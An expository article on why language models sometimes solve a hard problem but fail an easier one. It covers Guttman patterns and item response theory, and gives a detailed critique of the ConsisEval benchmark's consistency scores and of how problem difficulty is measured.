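# Language models that solve harder problems but fail easier ones

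## Why solving a hard problem should predict solving an easier one

A large language model is a program that learns from an enormous amount of text to produce its own text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. They can solve math and programming problems that most people wouldn't know how to start, but they occasionally solve a hard problem and fail an easier one that requires the same skills. Since 2024, researchers have measured this hard-easy inconsistency, mostly with easy-hard pairs, in which one problem is a harder version of the other.

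One such pair is about Pokémon cards. In the easy problem, Kenny sells cards at $1.50 each to buy a $100 ticket and has $50 left after buying it. He still has a third of his collection. How many cards did he start with? He raised $150, so he sold 100 cards. Those were two-thirds of his collection, so he started with 150. The hard problem includes all of this and adds more steps. Kenny started with five times as many cards as Eily has, John has 37 more than Eily, and Mary has four times as many as John. How many does Mary have? The answer is 268.

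Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems if They Can Solve Harder Ones?*, gave both problems to GPT-4, then one of the strongest models available. It answered 268 to the hard problem, after correctly working out that Kenny began with 150 cards. When the researchers asked only for Kenny's starting number, it answered 100. It had set up the right equation, but when it multiplied by 3/2 to clear a fraction, it in effect multiplied one side twice.

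Solving a hard problem but failing an easier one is odd because the hard problem contains the easy one. In Yang and colleagues' problem pairs, the steps required by the easy problem must be a proper subset of those required by the hard one. Barring a lucky mistake, anyone who gets the hard answer has already solved the easy problem. People rely on this inference constantly. A teacher who has watched a pupil get through long division, for example, does not go back to check subtraction. Yang and colleagues put human consistency at 100% in theory, leaving carelessness aside, but they tested no people, so the figure is an assumption. Carelessness is also a large exception, and researchers in test theory, the study of how to infer ability from answers, have been working on it since the middle of the last century.

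### The Guttman pattern

The strict form of the inference comes from research on American soldiers in the Second World War. *Measurement and Prediction* (Stouffer, Guttman and colleagues, 1950) introduces it with questions about height. A man who says he is over six feet tall must also say he is over five feet six, unless he is careless. Three such questions have eight possible combinations of yes-or-no answers, but only four are consistent.

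The same book applies the idea to problems. Samuel Stouffer lists three calculus exercises and remarks that a person who can do the hardest is unlikely to fail the other two. Louis Guttman, after whom the pattern is named, imagines a short statistics test about a population in which 60% of voters are Democrats. Test-takers must find the probability first that one voter picked at random is a Democrat, then that two are, and finally that at least three out of ten are. If the test behaves as he supposes, anyone who scores 2 got the first two questions right and the third wrong, because nobody who can answer the third would miss the second.

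In a perfect Guttman pattern, a test-taker solves every problem up to some level of difficulty and none above it. The table has five invented test-takers and five problems, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Test-taker | Problem 1 (easiest) | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 | Problem 5 (hardest) | Score | Guttman errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
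| Ben | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Cara | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dev | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Eva | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The last column counts Guttman errors. *Weighted Guttman Errors* (Koopman, Zijlstra and van der Ark, 2017) defines a Guttman error as a pair of problems in which the easier one is answered wrong and the harder one right. Five problems make ten pairs. Dev missed problem 2 but solved problems 3 and 4, so two of the ten pairs, 2–3 and 2–4, are errors. Eva missed two easy problems and solved three harder ones, which makes six errors (two times three). Ben, Dev and Eva all have a score of 3.

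In this tradition, an easier problem is one that more people get right, whereas Yang and colleagues judge difficulty by the steps a problem requires. The two measures usually agree, and the count works the same way with either.

Guttman did not expect real answers to form a perfect scale, as Ana's do. He measured how close a set of answers came by the share that could be reconstructed from the scores alone, and he accepted about 90%. One of the book's better scales ranks symptoms of fear under fire, from a pounding heart, which was common, to loss of bladder control, which was rare. It reached 92%, but only after the researchers dropped "cold sweat", which did not fit the order. These are reports of symptoms rather than solutions to problems, but they show that people's answers are not always perfectly consistent.

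### From a strict rule to a curve

The usual fix is to replace Guttman's rule with a probability. A graph for a single problem can show how the chance of a right answer depends on the test-taker's ability. Under Guttman's rule, this graph is a step that jumps from zero to one at a certain ability. Item response theory, the branch of test theory that succeeded the rule, uses a smooth S-shaped curve instead, called the item response curve. The chance rises gradually from small for weak test-takers to large for strong ones, and in the simplest versions the problem's difficulty is the ability at which the chance is one half. An easier problem's curve lies further to the left, so a test-taker of any given ability is more likely to solve the easier problem.

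In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the curves of all problems have the same shape. If θ is the test-taker's ability and *b* is the problem's difficulty, the probability of a right answer is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)). This probability is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 88% when ability is two units higher, and 95% when it is three units higher. It never reaches 100%, so the model allows for careless mistakes.

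We should therefore expect some Guttman errors. Suppose the curves give an ordinary test-taker chances of 95%, 85%, 60%, 30% and 10% on the five problems, and that the result on one problem doesn't affect the others. The probabilities of the six perfect patterns add up to 69%. In the other 31% of sittings, the test-taker makes at least one Guttman error.

Specialists are suspicious of answers that show no randomness. The note *Guttman Coefficients and Rasch Data* describes the Rasch model as a "stochastic Guttman model", meaning Guttman's order with chance added. *Dichotomous mean-square fit statistics*, a reference page for Winsteps, which is software that fits Rasch models, divides a string of answers into a stretch of right ones, a transition and a stretch of wrong ones. It lists the pure Guttman pattern as a departure from the model because the pattern has too little randomness. We should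 therefore expect a mixture of right and wrong answers near the limit of a person's ability.

Person-fit statistics show whether a test-taker's answers contain more surprises of this kind than the curves predict. *Simplicity Above Elegance* (Sinharay, 2026) analyses person-fit statistics that compare each answer with the probability the curve gives it at that person's ability. Examiners use such statistics to look for cheating.

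Researchers now fit the same curves to language models, with models in place of pupils. A steep curve comes close to Guttman's step. A flat one means that ability has little effect on whether a model solves the problem, and *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) notes that even some high-ability models failed such a problem. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares curves for the same questions in different languages. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, 21% of the questions differed significantly in difficulty between English and Spanish, and 69% between English and Swahili. Counting Guttman errors requires a fixed order of difficulty, and for language models translation alone can change that order.

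### Success probability, inverted outcomes and reversed pairs

The probability of success is easier to estimate for a language model than for a person. The model writes its answer a small piece at a time and normally picks each piece by a weighted random draw, so it may answer the same question differently in a fresh conversation. Each question therefore has a success probability, which is the chance that the model answers it correctly in one sampled attempt. Yang and colleagues treat this probability as fixed for each model and question, and treat attempts as independent because nothing carries over from one to the next.

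We can estimate a model's chance of answering a question correctly by asking the question many times and counting the correct answers. Yang and colleagues took twenty answers per question from the smaller models they tested. This doesn't work with a pupil, who would remember the question by the second attempt. Test theorists instead use the curve to estimate a person's chance from their answers to other questions and from other people's answers.

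Suppose a model is better at the easy problem in an easy-hard pair, as it should be, with a success probability of 0.9 on the easy problem and 0.8 on the hard one. It tries each problem once.

| | Hard problem right | Hard problem wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy problem right** | 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% | 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% |
| **Easy problem wrong** | 0.1 × 0.8 = 8% | 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% |

With one attempt at each problem, the model gets the hard one right and the easy one wrong in 8% of cases. This inverted outcome is a Guttman error. Among a thousand pairs like this, about eighty will come out inverted, even though the model is no worse at the easy problem in any pair.

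In a reversed pair, the model has a higher probability of solving the hard problem than the easy one. If those probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, an inverted outcome, in which the model solves only the hard problem, occurs 32% of the time (0.8 × 0.4). The model solves only the easy problem 12% of the time. The most common result, at 48%, is still that it solves both, so someone who tried the pair once would probably not see an inversion. A single attempt at each problem can neither establish a reversed pair nor rule one out.

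Chance can explain only a limited rate of inverted outcomes, in which a model solves the hard problem but fails the easy one. Let *e* be the model's probability of solving the easy problem and *h* its probability of solving the hard one. If the attempts are independent, an inverted outcome has probability *h*(1 − *e*). When *e* is at least as large as *h*, this is at most *h*(1 − *h*), which never exceeds 25%. So a pair that comes out inverted more often than that, over enough attempts, must be a reversed pair, meaning the model is more likely to solve the hard problem than the easy one.

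Reversed pairs are also the ones that break the inference from hard to easy. In the Kenny example, the model must find Kenny's cards before it can find Mary's. If it finds Kenny's cards nine times out of ten on either question, and then completes the remaining steps eight times out of nine, it solves the hard problem 0.9 × 8/9 = 0.8 of the time. The extra steps can only lower the success rate. So if the model is more likely to solve the hard problem, it must either get through the shared steps less often when they are the whole question, or reach the hard answer by a route that avoids them. An inverted outcome needs no such explanation, because a single slip on the easy problem can cause it.

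The Pokémon card case is certainly an inverted outcome, because we can read both of GPT-4's answers. Yang and colleagues also present it as a reversed pair, one of several on which they found GPT-4 more likely to solve the hard problem. But attempts with GPT-4 cost money, so they stopped after three per problem if at least one was right, and continued to a maximum of twenty only if all three were wrong. With three attempts at each problem, the earlier model that solves the easy problem with probability 0.9 and the hard one with probability 0.8 would still solve the hard problem more often about 15% of the time, by luck alone. With twenty attempts at each, the figure only falls to 13%, because ties, which make up nearly half of the results with three attempts, become much rarer. With a hundred attempts, it drops to about 2%. The Pokémon pair may really be reversed, but three attempts are weak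 evidence for it.

Yang and colleagues considered counting the pairs in which a model is more likely to solve the easy problem than the hard one. They dropped this measure because, when the two probabilities were close, it took too many attempts to tell which was higher. Their consistency score is the probability that a model solves the easy problem given that it has solved the hard one. It averages over all the pairs, and in the case they checked, it stabilized after about five attempts per question.

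## What makes one problem easier than another

A failure counts as hard-easy inconsistency only if the failed problem is easier than one the model solved. Researchers decide which problem is easier in four ways. One is inclusion, the rule from Yang and colleagues that the harder problem must require everything the easier one does, and more. Researchers can also ask experts, count how many people solve each problem, or count how many language models do. These methods agree on simple enough pairs but disagree on many others, so a failure can be inconsistent by one measure and not by another.

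### Inclusion

Yang and colleagues illustrate inclusion with a pair of problems about houses. In both, John has two houses with three bedrooms each. The easy problem asks how many bedrooms there are. The hard one adds that each bedroom has two windows and asks how many windows there are. To get the answer of 12, a solver must first find that there are six bedrooms, which solves the easy problem.

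They apply the same criterion to programming and to following instructions. In one instruction pair, the easy request is for a children's riddle about auspices without any commas, and the hard request adds that the riddle must have at least six sentences. This is the strictest form of inclusion, because any riddle that meets the hard request also meets the easy one.

In some of the math pairs, the hard problem includes the easy one only loosely. In one pair, George has 200 bananas and 45% more pears than bananas, and the easy question is how many fruits he has (490). In the hard question, he also has oranges and apples, each fruit has a price, and the solver must find their total value. Both solutions use the 290 pears, but the hard one doesn't need the total number of fruits. The hard problem therefore contains the last step of the easy one only if a "step" is a kind of operation, such as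 addition, rather than a particular calculation.

As the Pokémon card example showed, if a model gets through the shared steps equally often in both questions, the extra steps of the harder one can only lower its success rate. But a model may not get through the shared steps equally often, even when the harder problem includes every step of the easier one, because it also has to read the question and pick out what matters, and the shorter question is sometimes more confusing.

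In three of the five pairs that Yang and colleagues present as reversed, the easy question has a difficulty that the hard one lacks.

One pair of questions is about a team of four painters who work for 3/8 of a day, every day for three weeks. The easy question is how many hours each painter worked. The answer is nine hours a day for 21 days, or 189 hours. GPT-4 calculated 189 but mistook it for the whole team's total and divided it by four, although the number of painters is only a distraction here. In the hard question, the painters earn 80 yuan an hour, and the solver must find how much of a 70,000-yuan budget is left after paying all four. This calculation requires the number of painters, and GPT-4 used it correctly.

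In another pair, Jen pays $400 for travel supplies, and her tickets cost 50% more than the supplies. How much does travel cost? The official answer is $1,000, but GPT-4 counted only the tickets and answered $600, which is a defensible reading of the question. The hard version adds the cost of accommodation and refers to "total travel expenses", so everything clearly counts. GPT-4 added everything up and got the right answer.

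The third pair is about a beanstalk that starts at four feet and doubles in height every day. The easy question is how many days it takes to grow taller than a window 20 feet up. The answer is three, but GPT-4 counted the starting height as day 1 and answered four. In the hard question, Mark cuts the beanstalk on the third day after planting it and sells the part above the window. The solver has to calculate the height on that day, but the day is given. This pair fails the inclusion criterion itself, because that day is the answer to the easy question.

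The Pokémon pair is sound, and so is one about dancing. Hallie practices for one hour on Tuesdays, two on Thursdays, and twice as long on Saturdays as on Tuesdays. When asked for the total, GPT-4 doubled Thursday's practice instead of Tuesday's and answered seven instead of five. The hard question includes the same sentence about Saturday among several others, and GPT-4 answered that question correctly. Yang and colleagues chose the five pairs as illustrations, so they don't show how many of the other pairs have flaws.

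If a hard problem includes the steps of an easier one, solving it shows that a model can carry out those steps, but not that it can do everything the easier question requires. The easier question may also require the model to ignore a stray number or guess which costs the questioner has in mind, when the hard one doesn't. Before calling a failure inconsistent, we should check that the hard problem requires the steps of the easy one and that the easy question has only one reasonable answer. The beanstalk and Jen's trip questions fail this check.

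The painters example is harder to judge. GPT-4 wrote in its answer to the hard question that each painter had worked 189 hours, so it seems fair to expect the same number when the easy question asks only for that. But the easy question also contains a number that isn't needed, and the failure is at least partly due to that distraction. To isolate its effect, researchers would have to add an unneeded number to the hard question too, or remove it from the easy one.

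### Expert judgement

In most pairs of problems, neither is part of the other. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) prints two problems from HARP, a collection of competition mathematics. In one, the solver must find (x + 2)² given that √(x + 2) = 2. In the other, the solver must find z + 6/z for a complex number z that satisfies 12|z|² = 2|z + 2|² + |z² + 1|² + 31. Any math teacher would call the square-root problem easier, even though it isn't part of the other.

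Experts can rank a problem about complex numbers as harder than one about square roots, but solving the harder problem is weaker evidence that the solver can do the easier one. We expect a person who can work with complex numbers to manage square roots because people usually learn square roots first. A language model may not have learned them in that order.

Experts are also slow and expensive, so researchers might ask a language model for the ratings instead. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works by giving more than 20 models exam questions with the correct answers and asking how difficult students would find each one. The questions came from a US medical licensing exam, a Cambridge reading test, and the reading and math parts of the SAT, the American college admission test, and their true difficulty was known from real students'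 results.

Li and colleagues compared the two orders with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.41 on SAT math and only 0.13 on the medical exam. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had the highest average correlation over the four exams, at 0.44. The newer and stronger GPT-5 reached only 0.34.

If both measures of difficulty follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.4 means that the two rankings disagree on the order of about 36% of randomly chosen pairs of problems. If the rankings were unrelated, they would disagree on about 50%.

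The models mostly erred by rating questions as too easy. Li and colleagues suggest that strong solvers have trouble simulating students' limitations. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) reports that the more recent GPT 5.4 also tends to underestimate difficulty on a large reading and writing test. A model's ratings are therefore a poor substitute for an expert's, and they don't necessarily improve as the model gets better at answering the questions.

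### How often people succeed

Counting how many people solve a problem measures its difficulty without relying on anyone's opinion. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) uses the *New York Times* Spelling Bee, a daily puzzle in which players make words from seven letters. Each word must have at least four letters and include one required letter, and players may repeat letters. If the letters are A, G, I, L, N, O and W, and W is required, "wagon" counts but "along" doesn't.

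The study used 58 puzzles from the summer of 2025, with results from 10,000 players for each. The share of players who found a given word ranged from 3% to 97%. Language models then had to list as many words as possible for each puzzle. The 39 configurations tested differed in the model, how much text it could write, and whether it reasoned first. Thirty used Alibaba's Qwen3 models, six used Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and three used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini.

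The rank correlation between the words people missed and those a model missed ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 across models. Some words that nearly all people found were among those the models missed most.

| Word | Players who found it | Model attempts that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| toon | 92% | 92% |
| data | 91% | 94% |
| ammo | 90% | 94% |
| papa | 89% | 96% |
| annotation | 86% | 97% |
| loll | 83% | 98% |

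The models missed most words, so these miss rates are less striking than they look. Based on the success rates that Tuck and Verma give for each word length, the average miss rate was about 83% for all words and a little over 72% for four-letter words. Much of this is due to the weaker Qwen3 models. Even the best Qwen3 configuration found less than a quarter of the words, while GPT-5-mini found 68% at its best. But only three of the 39 configurations used GPT-5-mini. If it had found "toon" every time and the other models never had, the miss rate would still be 92%, so the table doesn't show that the strongest models miss these words. The players also had an advantage because the website offers hints, such as how many of the remaining words start with each letter.

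"Data" is one of the easiest words for people but harder than average for these models. Word length explains some of the disagreement between people and models about which words are hard. People's success rate is about 1.3 times as high on four-letter words as on words of seven letters or more. For the models, the ratio ranges from 1.5 to over 71.

Finding a more obscure word doesn't require finding "data". A model that finds the obscure word and misses "data" makes a Guttman error by the human order of difficulty, but it doesn't fail at anything it has just shown it can do. This is a weaker kind of inconsistency than GPT-4's mistake with the Pokémon cards.

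Models can also solve problems that people get wrong. *The Shared Word* (2026) sorts 200 Dutch word puzzles by how many of three human judgements were correct. Models generally did better on the puzzles that more people solved. Aya Expanse 32B, for example, solved 18% of the puzzles with no correct human judgements and 47% of those with three. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles with no correct human judgements. Inspecting these puzzles by hand revealed no single cause, and the model seemed better at coming up with candidate answers and choosing between them. With only three judgements per puzzle, some of the 43 may not be very hard for people in general.

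Agreement can look better when researchers compare whole tasks instead of single questions. *HUME* (2025), which compared people and models on text tasks in several languages, found a rank correlation of 0.52 across 19 combinations of task and language. A task-level correlation is of little help with easy-hard pairs, because both problems usually belong to the same task.

"Hard for people" can also mean other things. Some researchers ask people how difficult they expect a problem to be for others. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), which is about grading short answers, calls a question hard for humans when human graders disagree about the scores. The questions that models graded badly were not reliably the same ones.

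### How often other models succeed

If a problem's difficulty for people is a poor guide to its difficulty for models, researchers can instead measure how many models fail it. Bao and colleagues defined a problem's difficulty as the share of eight models, of various families and sizes, that got it wrong. They used 500 problems from HARP and 500 from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC).

Both collections come with difficulty labels derived from people, so Bao and colleagues could compare how hard the problems are for people and for models. The rank correlation was 0.35 on HARP and 0.54 on the AMC problems. Under the bell-curve assumption, the same problem would be harder for both people and models in about 62% of HARP pairs and 69% of AMC pairs.

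The order of difficulty also depends on which models are used to measure it. Bao and colleagues split eight models into two groups of four in all 35 possible ways and compared the groups' rankings. The median correlation was 0.82 on the AMC problems (range 0.68 to 0.87) and 0.46 on HARP (range 0.37 to 0.53). So models largely share an order of difficulty on the AMC problems that differs from the human one, but on HARP they agree with one another barely more than they agree with people. Chance may be part of the reason, because the HARP problems were multiple-choice, so a model could guess the right letter, and a group of four models can produce only five levels of difficulty.

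Other studies with more models also found weak agreement with people. Li and colleagues used a Rasch model to rank exam questions by difficulty from their models' answers, and this ranking matched real students' results even less well than the models' ratings had. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used results from thousands of models and found that the number of steps in a problem correlated with its difficulty for models at 0.49 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, but at −0.08 on the harder MATH set.

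Bao and colleagues mainly tested whether a single model's uncertainty indicates how difficult a problem is for other models. They had each problem rewritten in seven ways that kept its meaning, for example as a dialogue or in Chinese, and measured how often a model's answers to the seven versions differed. The more the answers differed, the more of the other models tended to fail the problem, with average correlations of 0.53 on HARP and 0.56 on the AMC problems. The link also appeared among problems the model had answered correctly, so unstable answers can indicate difficulty even when the original answer is right.

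For example, the two HARP problems produced an inverted outcome for Qwen3-8B, one of the eight models. It failed the square-root problem, which the other seven solved, and solved the complex-number problem, which six of them failed. The outcome is inverted whether difficulty is judged by experts or by the other models' results. But Qwen3-8B solved all seven rewritten versions of the square-root problem and only two of the seven versions of the complex-number problem, so the pair is very unlikely to be reversed.

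Defining difficulty by which problems models fail is partly circular. When Qwen3-8B fails the square-root problem, the problem counts as harder, because Qwen3-8B is one of the eight models used to measure difficulty. The effect is small with eight models. When Bao and colleagues examined a model's uncertainty, they avoided the effect by calculating difficulty from the other seven models.

With fewer models, the circularity can make some inconsistencies impossible. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), a study of how much models vary between repeated attempts at a task, ranks 200 tasks by the average success rate of the same four models that it tests. A task is easy if that average is at least 80%. If each model makes the same number of attempts and one fails every time, the average can't exceed 75%, so none of the four models can fail an easy task every time. If difficulty is measured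 with only one model, the problem it solves less often is harder by definition, and reversed pairs can't exist.

Ranking problems by other models' results doesn't help when those models share the weakness of the model under study. Over 90% of the model attempts missed "data" in the Spelling Bee, so it counts as a hard word by the models' results and a miss is expected, even though it is an easy word by the players' results and missing it should be surprising. A ranking from other models can reveal a failure specific to one model, like Qwen3-8B's on the square root. To find the easy problems that most models get wrong, researchers need a difficulty ranking that doesn't come from models.

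## How inconsistency is measured with pairs of problems

Yang and colleagues published their pairs as a benchmark, a set of test questions with known answers, called ConsisEval. It has 732 pairs in three fields. The easy problems come from older public benchmarks, and each hard problem is the easy one in its pair with something added.

The 298 easy math problems come from GSM8K, whose word problems take two to eight steps to solve. Yang and colleagues chose only three-step problems, because longer ones would have been difficult to make harder. The 164 easy programming problems are the whole of HumanEval. For each one, the model writes a short Python function, which a program runs on test cases. The other 270 easy problems are instructions from IFEval, such as a request for a riddle without commas. IFEval's instructions have up to three constraints that a program can check, and Yang and colleagues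 kept only the instructions with one constraint.

GPT-4 wrote several drafts of each hard problem from a prompt containing a few examples, the easy problem with its answer, and the inclusion rule. Human annotators picked the best draft, checked that it was harder than the easy problem and that its answer was right, and corrected any mistakes.

Models make many mistakes when they write test problems, so the human check is important. *HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) used another model, DeepSeek-V2.5, to write harder versions of the same HumanEval problems. Only 64% of the draft solutions ran correctly in the first round, and 100% did in the third round of manual correction.

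ConsisEval's annotators missed at least one error. In one of Yang and colleagues' example pairs, the easy task is to return the length of a string, and the hard task is to return the combined length of two strings. The first line of the hard task declares that the function returns a string, but the test cases require a number, so a model that follows the declaration will fail.

### The consistency score

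Suppose we pick a pair at random and the model tries each problem once. As before, *e* is its probability of solving the easy problem and *h* is its probability of solving the hard one. The probability that it solves the hard problem in a random pair is the average of *h* over all pairs, which is its accuracy on the hard problems.

The two attempts are independent, so the model solves both problems of a particular pair with probability *e* × *h*. For a random pair, this probability is the average of *e* × *h*. The consistency score (CS) is the probability of solving both problems divided by the probability of solving the hard one:

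CS = Σ(*e* × *h*) / Σ*h*

Here Σ is the sum over all pairs. CS is therefore an average of the model's success probabilities on the easy problems, each weighted by how often the model solves the paired hard problem, so a pair doesn't count if the model never solves its hard problem.

We can rewrite the formula to show how CS depends on accuracy. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, a number that is positive if two quantities tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. Dividing by the hard accuracy gives:

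CS = easy accuracy + (covariance of *e* and *h*) / hard accuracy

If a model improves by five percentage points on every easy problem, its CS also rises by five points, even though the covariance hasn't changed. A higher CS can therefore just mean higher accuracy.

The following example has three pairs and two invented models, which do equally well on the hard problems.

| Success probability | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Accuracy |
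|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problem, both models | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Easy problem, model A | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Easy problem, model B | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |

For model A, CS is (0.9 + 0.6 + 0) / 1.5 = 1.00. For model B, it is (0.36 + 0.6 + 0) / 1.5 = 0.64. The covariance is 0.10 for A and −0.08 for B. Dividing each covariance by the hard accuracy of 0.5 gives +0.20 and −0.16, which are the differences between each model's CS and the easy accuracy of 0.80.

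Models A and B have the same accuracy as each other on both easy and hard problems, but only B is inconsistent. It solves the hard problem in pair 1 nine times out of ten but fails the easy one more than half the time. Model A also usually fails the easy problem in pair 3, but it never solves the hard version, so that failure isn't inconsistent.

Yang and colleagues found that CS was higher than easy accuracy for all the models they tested, and they suggest that answering hard questions correctly helps a model answer easy ones. But each attempt in their setup starts afresh, so a model can't benefit from an earlier answer. The result shows only that the covariance is positive, meaning that on pairs where a model often solves the hard problem, it also tends to be good at the easy one, perhaps because both are about something it handles well.

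CS requires paired problems, which most benchmarks don't have. *Omni-MATH* (2024), a benchmark of olympiad-level math problems with difficulty ratings, instead measures how steadily a model's accuracy falls over four bands of difficulty. Accuracy fell with difficulty for every model. These accuracies are averages over each band, so a model can do better on the easy band than on the hard one and still fail many individual easy problems.

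### Separating consistency from accuracy

Yang and colleagues introduced the relative consistency score (RCS) to show how consistent a model is for its level of accuracy. They imagine other models with the same success probabilities on the hard problems, but with the success probabilities on the easy problems rearranged among the pairs. Models A and B are related in this way, because both have the easy probabilities 1, 1 and 0.4.

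CS is highest when the largest easy probabilities are paired with the largest hard ones, as in model A, and lowest when they are paired with the smallest, as in model B. However these probabilities are paired, CS stays between 0.64 and 1.00. For real models, the limits were sometimes close to 0 and 1, so Yang and colleagues considered them too loose and replaced them with two estimates.

The lower bound is based on the assumption that even a very inconsistent model's results on easy and hard problems will be unrelated, and that it won't be systematically worse at the easy problems whose hard versions it can solve. The covariance is then zero, and CS equals easy accuracy, which is 0.80 in the example.

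For the upper bound, they assume that a perfectly consistent model's success probability is higher on the easy problem than on the hard one by the same amount in every pair. This amount is the difference between the two accuracies, which is 0.3 in the example. Adding it to the hard probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0 gives easy probabilities of 1.2, 0.9 and 0.3. The upper bound is then (1.2 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0) / 1.5 = 1.08. But CS is a probability, so it can't be higher than 1. The bound is too high because the assumption gives the easy problem in pair 1 an impossible success probability of 1.2.

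RCS is the position of CS between the two bounds:

RCS = (CS − lower bound) / (upper bound − lower bound)

Model A has an RCS of 0.20 / 0.28 = 0.71, although no arrangement of its probabilities could make it more consistent. Model B has an RCS of −0.16 / 0.28 = −0.57, which is below the supposed minimum of zero.

The same flaw affects real models. If a model solves even one hard problem every time and is better at the easy problems on average, the assumption behind the upper bound implies that its success probability on the paired easy problem is above 100%. The upper bounds Yang and colleagues report are all below 100% because they average over many pairs. But a strong model solves many hard problems every time, so the perfectly consistent model it is compared with can't exist.

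RCS has a simpler interpretation. The upper bound works out as easy accuracy plus the variance of *h* divided by hard accuracy, where the variance measures how widely the hard probabilities are spread. After cancelling, we get:

RCS = (covariance of *e* and *h*) / (variance of *h*)

RCS is the slope of a regression line on a graph with one dot per pair. The horizontal axis shows the model's probability of solving the hard problem, and the vertical axis shows its probability of solving the easy one. RCS is 1 if the easy probability rises as fast as the hard one, and 0 if the line is flat.

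The line is also flat for a model that solves every easy problem every time. Such a model can't be inconsistent, so its CS is 1, but its RCS is 0. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus came close to this in math, with 96.5% accuracy on easy problems and an RCS of 0.6%. Yang and colleagues interpret a low RCS as room to become more consistent, but it may also mean that the model already solves almost all the easy problems.

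An earlier measure, from *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (Johnson and Marasović, 2023), avoids bounds that are impossible to reach. It applies to pairs of slightly different questions that draw on the same knowledge, such as which of two plant genera has more species and which has fewer. A model is consistent on a pair if it gets both questions right. Suppose a model correctly answers 130 of the 200 questions in 100 pairs. It must then get both right in at least 30 pairs, and can do so in at most 65.

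Johnson and Marasović considered every way of distributing a model's correct answers among the 200 questions, and calculated the share of these ways that have no more fully correct pairs than the model has. RCS instead uses a measure similar to how far a model is between the two limits above. A model with 130 correct answers and 45 fully correct pairs scores 93%, while one with 150 correct answers and 55 fully correct pairs scores only 37%. The second model is better in practice, but it scores lower because luck alone would give about 56 fully correct pairs at its accuracy.

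The calculation treats all questions as equally difficult, so it would need changes to suit easy-hard pairs. But it shows that RCS has an odd lower bound. When the results on the two questions of a pair are unrelated, a model scores near the middle of the range on Johnson and Marasović's measure but at the bottom on RCS. Model B's results are worse than unrelated, so its RCS is negative.

Loevinger's H, a coefficient from test theory that dates from 1947, would fix the upper bound at 1. Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026) took inspiration from it in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*. H divides the covariance by the largest covariance possible given how often people answer each question correctly. In the example, model A would get 0.10 / 0.10 = 1 and model B would get −0.08 / 0.10 = −0.8. For a model that solves every easy problem, the result is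 zero divided by zero, which is undefined. This seems better than a score of 0, because such a model's results contain no information about whether its failures are consistent.

### Estimating the probabilities

All of these formulas require success probabilities, so the scores are only as accurate as the estimates of those probabilities. Yang and colleagues always made twenty attempts per question only with the smaller open models. With the large open models and the commercial ones, they stopped early, as they did with GPT-4. They made three attempts and, if all three failed, continued until the first right answer or the twentieth attempt. A model that first succeeds on its eighth attempt therefore gets an estimate of 1/8.

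Early stopping concentrates attempts on the questions that a model rarely solves. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a question on each attempt, there is a 73% chance that it fails three times in a row and appears unable to solve the question. With twenty attempts, the chance that it fails every time drops to 12%.

However, early stopping overstates low probabilities. If the model solves the 10% question once in the first three attempts, the estimate is 33%, and the model gets no further attempts that could correct it. If the first three attempts all fail, the model gets up to seventeen more. The average estimate for this question is about 18%. Questions of medium difficulty also usually get only three attempts. A model that solves a question 60% of the time has a 22% chance of solving it three times in a row, which gives an estimate of 100%.

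Yang and colleagues saw CS settle after about five attempts per question and RCS after about fifteen when they tested Llama3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on the math pairs.

CS probably settles sooner because it depends on sums over hundreds of pairs, where estimates that are too high largely cancel out those that are too low. The errors don't cancel out in RCS because it divides by the variance of the hard probabilities, which random errors tend to increase. For instance, two hard problems that a model is equally likely to solve may come out at two and four successes in five attempts, which makes their estimated probabilities differ.

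With too few attempts, RCS therefore comes out too low. If the true probabilities of solving the hard questions were spread evenly between 0 and 1, five attempts per question would reduce RCS to about 71% of its true value. Fifteen attempts would give 88%, and twenty would give 91%. Early stopping probably causes a larger reduction, since it usually ends sampling after three attempts. Yang and colleagues used it only for the larger models, so part of the difference in RCS between large and small models may come from early stopping.

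Neither score counts reversed pairs. The consistent rate, a measure that Yang and colleagues dropped, would have counted them, but it needs many more attempts than CS. Averaging over many pairs doesn't reduce the number of attempts needed, because each pair must be judged separately.

Halving the gap between two success rates roughly quadruples the number of attempts needed to tell them apart. A hundred attempts at each problem are enough to tell 0.9 from 0.8, as in the earlier example, but telling 0.86 from 0.84 takes about 2,500. A reversal that small hardly matters in practice, so researchers could look only for large ones, such as 0.8 against 0.6, which take about forty attempts at each problem to detect.

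### Leaked and faulty questions

A benchmark question leaks when it appears in a model's training data. The model may then recall the answer instead of working it out. Yang and colleagues represent a leak as an increase in the model's probability of answering that question correctly. The effect on CS depends on whether the easier or the harder question in the pair leaked.

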